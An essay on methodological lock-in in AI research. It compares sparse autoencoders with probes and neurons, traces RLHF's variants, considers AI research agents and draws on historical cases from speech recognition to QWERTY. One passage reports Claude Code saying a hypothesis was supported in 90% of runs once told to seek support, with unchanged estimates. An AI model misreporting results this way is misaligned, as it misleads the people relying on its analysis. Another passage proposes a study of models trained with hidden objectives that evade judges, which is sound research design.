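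Language models drift towards similar content even outside research. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic. The copies' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began. People discussing matched topics on Reddit ranged more widely. Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including more random sampling, mixing different models and injecting outside material every 30 rounds, but none reliably restored coherent variety. Research agents are in a better position because experiments give them information that a closed conversation lacks.

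In social science, agents' analyses have been at least as varied as those of human researchers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents analyse data that 73 human teams had already used to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the analysis 20 times from scratch. On average, Claude Code fitted 53 statistical models per run and Codex fitted 18, while a sample of 20 human teams fitted 16 each. No agent's model was identical to any human one, but the resulting estimates were broadly similar.

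So agents do not always converge on one approach. The agents in the social science study had no particular reason to, because many analyses were defensible and there was no leaderboard. Most of the variety was in choices such as which outcome to study, which countries to include and how to estimate an effect, which are differences of technique within an established way of answering the question. Codex used ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, in 95% of its runs. The result is good evidence that agents can explore the options a method offers, but an agent could try every option without asking whether the method suits the question.

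### Deciding that a method should be replaced

No agent in these studies had to decide whether its field should stop using a method. The closest decision was whether to restart a failing project, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study never chose to restart. This supports premise 3 when recognising failure takes judgement. But when a score showed the failure, the better agents in the speedrun changed course, so the premise is wrong for them.

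Alizadeh and colleagues found another reason to doubt agents' judgement. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. An agent's verdict on a method may be just as easy to sway. Given the same numbers, it might report progress if asked to improve sparse autoencoders, but recommend stopping if asked whether they were worth improving.

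A proper test would give agents a method with a serious flaw that its usual metrics do not reveal. It would also give them enough other evidence to find the flaw, and let them recommend abandoning the method. The test should include sound methods too, because an agent that always recommends abandoning the method is no more useful than one that never does. Models have also improved quickly, and most of these results come from models that already have successors.

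According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If so, the decision to replace a method must either be one of the few that people still make or come from agents whose ability to make it nobody has tested.

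## How sparse autoencoders and RLHF have fared so far

Researchers have worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models for about three years, and on RLHF for longer. Both have had time to attract heavy investment and serious doubts. Lock-in would be harmful if researchers kept using a method after a rival had beaten it and switching was worthwhile. SAEs have done worse than rival methods in several fair comparisons, so we can look for lock-in in how researchers reacted. RLHF's main rivals have been its own variants, which makes lock-in harder to detect.

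### The investment in SAEs

Interest in SAEs grew out of the argument that a network's individual neurons are poor units for understanding it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. SAEs offered a way to look for units that are easier to interpret.

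Few researchers outside industry could afford to train SAEs for every layer of a modern model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a ready-made set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The website Neuronpedia let people browse the features and their labels, and SAEBench gave designers of new SAEs a standard set of tests.

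*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's real activations at one layer, the model usually becomes as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq suspected that few outsiders realised this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

### Tests against simpler methods

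In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that did not measure sparsity or reconstruction. *AxBench* (2025) tested how well different methods could steer a model to work a given concept into its answers. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and prompting worked best. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used SAE features to classify text under difficult conditions and found no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers.

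Kantamneni and colleagues also noted that surprisingly few papers had reported negative results on SAEs. Their own experience, described in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, suggests one reason. Promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked for a strong baseline, and they admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win".

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results of its own. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, wanted a task they could describe without reference to interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and needs very little compute to train on labelled examples.

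The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous text. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

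Instead, the linear probe generalized better, rating a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to discard relevant information. On familiar test prompts, linear probes trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions of the activations scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the activations themselves. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower.

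SAEs did help clean the data. One feature that was good at separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Fixing such flaws probably improved the linear probe too, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues did not think one task was decisive, since harmful intent might be too vague a concept for a few features to capture, and they came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should win on this task. They changed their plans because other groups had found similar problems in classification, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and clear successes were rare. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority, kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They also recommended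 that future SAE research focus much less on optimising reconstruction and sparsity.

Seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, many of the people who had built it publicly moved away from SAEs, which is close to the opposite of lock-in. They did so after a test that was neutral between methods, whereas SAE designs had kept improving on the SAE metrics. However, linear probes were an unusually easy alternative to switch to, because they were older than SAEs, needed less compute and were well understood. It would be harder to leave a method if the only alternative were an undeveloped idea.

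### SAE work after DeepMind's decision

DeepMind continued to produce SAEs, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for the newer Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). Transcoders are similar networks that imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company's figures of about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first set, and over a trillion trained parameters.

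The release is weak evidence that past investment has locked DeepMind into SAEs. The team had given less priority only to understanding and improving SAEs, not to using them, and outsiders with a free set might discover uses that DeepMind had missed. The evidence would be stronger if DeepMind had passed over something more useful to make the release, but that is hard to judge from outside.

Other researchers have kept working on SAEs too. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs to detect hallucinations, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) evaluates SAEs from four public suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Some of this work is critical of SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can reconstruct artificial data well without recovering the features it contains, and that three simple baselines match fully trained SAEs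 on real activations.

Ready-made suites clearly attract research, since these papers could hardly have covered so many SAEs if each group had needed to train its own. But a handful of papers is too small a sample to estimate what share of interpretability research still goes into SAEs. And researchers who publish evidence against a method are not locked into it, even if they spend all their time on it.

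The trained SAEs are specific to one method, but the tools first used with them have also been useful for other methods. Researchers can load Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) through SAELens, an existing library, according to Google's page for the suite. Neuronpedia, which hosts a demo of the suite, now also offers tools for tracing circuits and for natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. AxBench can score any method that steers a model.

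### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups went back to the neurons that SAEs were supposed to improve on. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. A well-known circuit in Inception v1 had seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks nothing was hidden, because no later part of the network reads the car back out of that combination. After Cammarata changed Inception's architecture, but not its size or training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and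 100%.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages. Cammarata treats the number as a rough guide, not something to optimise.

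*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more exact measurements for another Qwen model. This one is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

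*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had argued three years earlier against using neurons as the basis for interpretability. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

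These results show that people can describe many neurons, but not that neurons do better where SAEs failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this more directly. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of method that beat SAEs on a similar task at DeepMind. However, neurons need no extra training.

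There may also be too many neurons to follow, even if each one makes sense. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This does not test Cammarata's 90% figure, which is about what each neuron does.

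### The case for keeping SAEs

SAEs would still have a use if neurons were clean. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Many SAEs, including a large part of Gemma Scope, work on the residual stream. Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, has also studied SAEs, and its *can saes capture neural geometry* describes three ways their straight directions can represent curved structures.

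Some of the evidence against SAEs may also have been unfair. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, partly because it used Neuronpedia's existing feature labels. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting.

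This comparison is somewhat generous to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best-matching features and took LoRA's score from the original benchmark. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests the new concepts were easier. Their method also needs labelled data, although part of the appeal of SAEs was finding concepts without it. Still, if they are right about the old labels, a shared resource built for SAEs made SAEs look worse than they were.

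agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the loss of interest an overcorrection, while admitting that SAEs were no help in agarriga's own research. Even imperfect SAEs can support the study of circuits if researchers add a term for whatever the SAE misses. When that term matters to a behaviour, they know that the features do not fully explain it. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, who found that SAE features respond to single concepts more cleanly than neurons do. This need not contradict Shone and Dunlap, since a neuron can respond to mixed inputs and still make one clear contribution.

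If Cammarata is right, much of the field spent about three years working around a problem that was smaller than it seemed. But it isn't clear that the field could have avoided this. Cammarata thinks that the early tools were weak and that newer architectures have made neurons easier to interpret, so neurons may have been a poor choice in 2023. Some researchers also kept studying neurons, so the field has existing work to build on if it returns to them.

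### What changed in RLHF and what stayed

RLHF has had no comparable moment of doubt, but developers have replaced one part of it after another:

| Change | What it replaced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Human comparisons | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
| Written principles (Constitutional AI) | Human judgements of harm | Fine-tuning, then comparisons and reinforcement learning |
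| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Comparisons and the frozen copy of the model |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Comparisons and learned reward | Sampling answers, scoring them and reinforcement learning |

Human raters, the reward model and reinforcement learning are all now optional, but no single change made developers discard everything. A team that adopted DPO could keep its preference data, and one that adopted checkable tasks could keep its reinforcement learning code. The benefits were also easy to see. AI comparisons are far cheaper than human ones, DPO needs one fewer network, and a program that checks a maths answer is usually harder to exploit than a reward model. Developers evidently switch techniques when the new one is cheaper and the old assets still have some use.

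The mathematics shows how much the variants have in common. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, each of them changes the model's weights roughly in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$ is the change that makes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely, and $w(x,y)$ scales that change. A negative weight makes the answer less likely. In RLHF, $w$ is typically the reward model's score minus the average score for that prompt. Suppose the model attempts a checkable maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. DPO gives the chosen and rejected answers equal and opposite weights, which shrink as the model learns to separate them.

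### Replacements or one loop

All of this can be described as scoring outputs and training the model towards the score, but that formula is too broad to show that developers are stuck in one loop. With a weight of 1 for every example, it also describes ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, and even pretraining. A more interesting version of the claim is about information, and says that developers are in the loop as long as everything the model learns in training about good behaviour comes from judgements of its outputs.

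AI feedback and DPO are then clearly variations, because both still rely on such judgements. Checkable tasks are a better candidate for replacing preference training. They reward a model for answers that can be verified as correct, not for answers that someone prefers, and they raise new puzzles, such as how to write a checker that a model cannot cheat. But most questions of honesty or harm have no such checker, so for those questions these tasks add to preference training more than they replace it.

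Developers can have a model use a written principle to choose the better of two answers, which is still a way of judging outputs. They can also train the model on text that explains the principle, which teaches it reasons that a score doesn't contain. The rewriting step in Constitutional AI is somewhere between the two, since the model is given a principle when it revises its answers but then trains only on the revised answers.

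An experiment could help to tell the two readings apart. Researchers would train a model to have a hidden objective while giving answers that no judge could distinguish from an honest model's. They would apply each RLHF variant to copies of this model, with equal labour for each variant, then test the copies in situations that reveal the objective. If the variants are all the same loop, a new judge, loss or checker should make little difference, because the answers already score well. If one variant removed the objective far more reliably than the others, it would make sense to call it a replacement, because it would be supplying something they lack.

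How developers react to real failures of this kind would also be informative. They might keep looking for better judges or turn to other evidence, such as the model's activations or training data.

Even if the RLHF variants are all versions of one loop, that does not prove lock-in. Linear probes outperformed SAEs on the same task, but the succession of RLHF variants includes no case of a method from outside the loop outperforming RLHF. RLHF may be dominant because it works, because people have invested so much in it, or because nobody has developed a serious rival.

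### From human researchers to agents

The SAE case is fairly encouraging about human researchers. Within about 17 months of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a leading team had tested its own method against a simple alternative, found that the alternative did better, and changed its plans. People have readily replaced parts of RLHF, but that is little evidence of whether they would give up its basic premise.

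Several things that helped with SAEs may be missing when agents do the research. Smith and colleagues chose a new test because they doubted the old ones, whereas the agents in the alignment experiments worked towards scores that people had set. Smith and colleagues also had to weigh several ambiguous results, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were bad at this kind of judgement.

The negative results also came from several groups with different approaches, though two of Kantamneni's coauthors were on the DeepMind team too. Many copies of one model may be less independent than these groups were. Human researchers can build a reputation by showing that a popular method fails, while an agent told to improve SAEs has no such incentive unless people provide one.

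However, agents have made the return to neurons more practical. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write their descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to select some of their neurons. So agents have already helped researchers explore an alternative to SAEs, though people chose that direction.

DeepMind's team changed course after a linear probe beat its SAEs. The tasks people prepare for agents could still prevent them from making the same correction. SAEScientist-Bench, released the year after DeepMind's decision, accepts only SAE features as answers, so an agent could not report that a linear probe worked better.

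## Historical cases of entrenched and abandoned methods

SAEs and RLHF are recent, but other fields have kept or dropped methods over decades. For each case, we can ask how much people had invested in the old method, whether they knew of a better one, what delayed or allowed the switch, and how long it took.

### Speech recognition and the fear of higher error rates

From the 1980s until about 2010, most speech recognition systems relied on hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each of which stands for part of a sound. The system cuts a recording into frames, about one every 10 milliseconds, and looks for the states $s_t$ that best explain the measurements $x_t$ in each frame. The joint probability is

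$$P(x,s) = \prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\,P(x_t \mid s_t)$$

The first factor is the chance that one state follows another, and the second is the chance that a state produces the sound in that frame. The formula assumes that each frame depends only on its own state. This is false for real speech, because the mouth moves smoothly from one sound to the next, but it makes training and search fast. Researchers spent years on refinements to compensate for the false assumption.

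They judged progress by the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words spoken, $S$ counts wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ words that nobody said.

In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) argued that pursuing only what lowers the word error rate often suppresses innovation. Years of tuning had brought the leading systems to a local minimum, so almost any sufficiently new approach would make results worse at first. Some of the approaches Bourlard cited eventually improved recognition, including one that first raised the error rate to 130%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, so 13 errors on a ten-word sentence give 130%. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a journal article under the same title. Their worry applies to hill-climbing agents, which would discard a method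 at 130% after one run.

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud in quiet conditions. Kuhn expected stubborn failures like this to loosen scientists' commitment to a paradigm. But error rates under HMMs were still falling, so researchers could reasonably expect further work on HMMs to close the gap.

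They also had an alternative. In a hybrid system, a neural network looks at the sound and estimates how probable each state is. Bayes' rule then turns that estimate into the quantity the HMM needs:

$$P(x_t \mid s_t) \propto \frac{P(s_t \mid x_t)}{P(s_t)}$$

*Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* (Morgan, Ellis and colleagues) describes a hybrid of this kind, which combined a new type of acoustic feature with conventional models to transcribe broadcast news. It was a minority approach, but its supporters could enter the same evaluations as everyone else.

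Around 2010, with more data and faster chips, deep neural networks began to outperform older methods in speech recognition. In 2011 a team at Microsoft used them to cut the error rate on recorded telephone conversations by about a third, and within roughly two years the largest companies had switched to them. At first these companies kept the hidden Markov model (HMM) and replaced only the part that scored each frame of audio. Later systems dropped the HMM altogether. This history is relevant to the changes in RLHF because it shows that replacing a method's parts one at a time can end in replacing the whole method.

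About 15 years passed between Bourlard's warning and the switch. It is unclear how much sooner a more tolerant field would have switched, since the networks of the 1990s were small and needed more powerful computers than anyone had at the time.

### Neural networks before suitable chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that this dependence on computers is general. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Hooker counts about three decades between the invention of most of the necessary algorithms and their wide acceptance.

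The obstacle was mostly one operation. A layer of a neural network computes

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

for every output $i$. None of these sums depends on another, so a chip with thousands of simple processors can work on thousands of them at once. The general-purpose processors of the time handled instructions one after another and fetched each number from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games and animation, turned out to be far better suited. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

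Software also held back neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. Symbolic AI, the main rival approach, consisted largely of such rules. Most of the specialised AI computers built in the 1980s were also better suited to logic programming. Chips for neural networks existed, but too few people wanted to buy them.

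Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers back methods that already have customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes Kuhn's similar point that the reigning paradigm shapes the development of new tools. Capsule networks, an image recognition design from 2017, may have been held back because they ran very slowly on GPUs, though they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips built for Transformers, the design behind today's language models, but grants that concentrating on methods that suit current hardware can also speed up progress.

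Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Besides suitable hardware, neural networks lacked large datasets and several training techniques, and in 1995 nobody had shown that they would outperform other methods. Given what people knew then, backing other methods was defensible, so most of this delay was regrettable but not an avoidable error. The investment that held neural networks back was also mostly in general-purpose computing rather than in rival AI methods.

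The hardware lottery probably matters less for alignment than it did for neural networks in the 1990s, because RLHF, SAEs and most of their plausible rivals work on ordinary neural networks and run on the same chips. But a method that requires models of a different design could face the same handicap as capsule networks.

### Reactors and keyboards

In two of the best-known cases of lock-in, experts still disagree about whether the losing option was better.

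Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. They make up most of the world's nuclear power plants. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) describes light water as a technology that dominates even though people consider it inferior, much as in Arthur's model. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines and paid for its development, so it had a long lead by the time a civilian market appeared. According to NEI Magazine, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and largely non-technical factors decided the outcome.

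Britain gave gas cooling the longest trial. It built 14 advanced gas-cooled reactors, but the first station it ordered took about 18 years to produce power, and Britain chose light water for its next plant. Gas cooling may have been worse, or 14 reactors, built to several different designs, may have been too few for engineers to learn what they would have learned from a hundred. Nobody can settle this without building many more full-size plants, which would take decades and cost billions. A field can therefore keep an inferior method because testing the alternatives would take too much time and money.

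*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 of these typewriters. Rivals offered other layouts, including one whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had the letters for over 70% of English words.

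Touch typing helped entrench the QWERTY layout. It spread from the late 1880s and was adapted from the beginning to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers preferred machines that typists could already use, and typists preferred to learn the layout that most employers had. By the mid-1890s newer machines no longer needed QWERTY to prevent jams, but manufacturers adopted it because they could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily retrain.

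David cited the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s as evidence that standardizing on QWERTY was a mistake. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that the Dvorak keyboard's extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. A magazine version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes a Navy experiment in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and gained 75% in speed, while 18 others practised on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Using averages alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment.

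A more careful test for the US government in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, who improved faster. This is good evidence against retraining people who already type, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Ergonomic studies suggest that the difference between the layouts is at most a few per cent.

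David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected to another of the critics' arguments, that companies with thousands of typists would have adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David called this circular because it assumes that markets correct such mistakes, which is the point in dispute. David also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on people who doubt that the market chose well.

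Laboratory evidence favours sceptics of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for persistent use of an inferior product in experimental markets and found no examples. However, experimenters have to decide in advance what each product is worth, while researchers choosing between new methods can't be certain what each method is worth.

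QWERTY is therefore a good example of path dependence but not of harmful lock-in. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about the best its designers could have managed in 1873 for a serious but temporary problem. Developers adopted RLHF when people could still judge most of a model's answers, and it could likewise remain in use after that is no longer true.

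Four decades after Dvorak ran the Navy study, David was still citing its result as fact. Critics of RLHF and SAEs could make a similar mistake. To show that alignment researchers are stuck with an inferior method, they need a comparison run by someone other than the rival method's inventor.

### Image recognition and translation

Elsewhere, researchers abandoned mature methods quickly. Until 2012, experts designed the features for most image recognition systems by hand, such as patterns of edges around a point, and a standard classifier learned to use those features to tell objects apart. A yearly contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program could name five categories for each test image and made an error if the right one was missing.

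In the ImageNet image-recognition competition, the winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto reached about 15% with a neural network they had trained in less than a week on two gaming GPUs. The runner-up's error rate was 26%. A year later, nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

Entrants to the ImageNet contest only had to submit category names, so the contest could score a method that used no hand-designed features. But ImageNet's size favoured methods that need a lot of data. The main earlier contest had only about ten thousand images, too few for a large neural network to learn from scratch, so the old methods might have stayed ahead under the same rules with less data.

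Machine translation had more to lose. Statistical systems split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table learned from existing translations, and searched for the best combination. In its original form, the method chose the English sentence $e$ for a foreign sentence $f$ by

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \; P(f \mid e)\,P(e)$$

where the first factor rewards faithful translation and the second rewards fluent English. By 2014 researchers had refined this approach for more than twenty years. They had Moses, a free toolkit that many groups used, and Google had run a public statistical translation service since 2006.

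In 2014 several groups built neural networks that read a whole sentence and wrote the translation directly. They almost immediately came close to matching the best statistical systems. In 2016 neural systems won most of the language pairs in the field's main yearly contest, and Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural one. Phrase tables and much of the code in Moses, a statistical translation toolkit, lost their value.

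Neural translation systems could be trained on the same parliamentary records and other collections of translated texts as the statistical systems. They could also be evaluated with the same tests, including BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU was biased, and had once placed a rule-based system far below where human judges placed it. But the yearly contests also used human judges, and BLEU's bias did not stop neural systems from winning.

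The switch was also simple for users because they only read the translations, whereas a typist who changes keyboards has to relearn a skill. Google both paid for the change and benefited from it, so it did not have to persuade thousands of people to switch together.

Researchers tried small neural translation models in the 1990s but dropped them because computers were too slow. The change to neural translation took nearly twenty years from those attempts, though only two years passed between the first competitive systems and the first large product. Translation therefore differs less from speech recognition than those two years alone suggest.

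### Old results that trained a new method

The Protein Data Bank shows that investment in established methods can help a later method. Biologists founded it in 1971 as a shared archive of protein structures, starting with seven. Determining a structure could take months or years of work with X-rays or, later, other instruments. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures, and Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids.

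AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive founded in 1971 with no such use in mind. The archive was still useful because it recorded results, the positions of atoms, in a common format that did not depend on the method used to find them. The preference pairs used in today's alignment training are harder to reuse because they leave out the raters' reasons.

Biologists also had a fair test. Since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest had asked entrants to predict, by any method, protein structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, far ahead of the other entries, and by the next contest many groups had built on it.

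AlphaFold replaced other prediction software more than it replaced experiments, which biologists still need to check its predictions and to study what it handles badly. It also inherited some limits from the archive of protein structures it was trained on. That archive mostly holds proteins that keep a stable shape long enough to measure, and AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that move between shapes. An automated researcher trained on results from RLHF or SAEs could inherit similar gaps, even if its own method is new.

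### After a leading scientist dies

Methods also persist because particular people support them. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on biomedical research.

Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They divided the scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields, using an algorithm that compares the content of papers and ignores citations. They then matched these with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death.

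| Papers in the subfield by | Change after the death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| Former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% (not reliably different from zero) |

Within five years of the scientist's death, extra papers by non-collaborators fully made up for the ones collaborators no longer wrote. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield. They worked on its mainstream questions but used more recent ideas from elsewhere and seldom built on the dead scientist's papers. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

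Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. The eminent scientists apparently did not keep them out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the main government funding panels, and three edited journals. Entry was weaker where former collaborators held influential positions or where the subfield was tightly knit, though these differences were often too small to be statistically reliable.

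The study does not show that the deaths were good for science. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they had shifted their effort from other work. The new papers also seldom overturned what a subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues add that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept real paradigm shifts. They also note that a dominant figure may help a young field make steady progress.

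Developers replace their AI models every few months, but this turnover may not make automated research less conservative than research by people. New ideas entered the biomedical subfields through outsiders, and a scientist's collaborators publish less in the subfield after the scientist dies. A new model is usually not much of an outsider. It may have learned from papers that its predecessor helped to write, and it often starts with the same code, leaderboard and project plan, since all of a model's files remain after a company retires it.

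If developers save the records of failed experiments, as Wen and colleagues would like, the next model will resemble a former collaborator even more closely. A model from another company, or one that has not seen the earlier results, would be closer to a newcomer. Researchers could test this by giving a new model an old problem, with and without its predecessor's reports, and comparing the methods it tries.

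The people in charge may matter more than either, because they still decide which projects get computing power and they remain in place when the model changes.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Investment in the old method | Was a better option known? | What delayed or allowed the switch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Decades of tuned HMM systems | Known from the 1980s, but not clearly better until about 2011 | Slow computers and a focus on short-term error rates, then GPUs | About 15 years from Bourlard's warning |
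| Neural networks in general | Ordinary processors, LISP and Prolog | Known, but unproven | Unsuitable hardware and too little data | About three decades |
| Light-water reactors | Naval development and many working plants | Disputed | Very expensive trials | No general switch |
| QWERTY | Typists' training | Disputed | Cost of retraining, for little or no gain | No switch |
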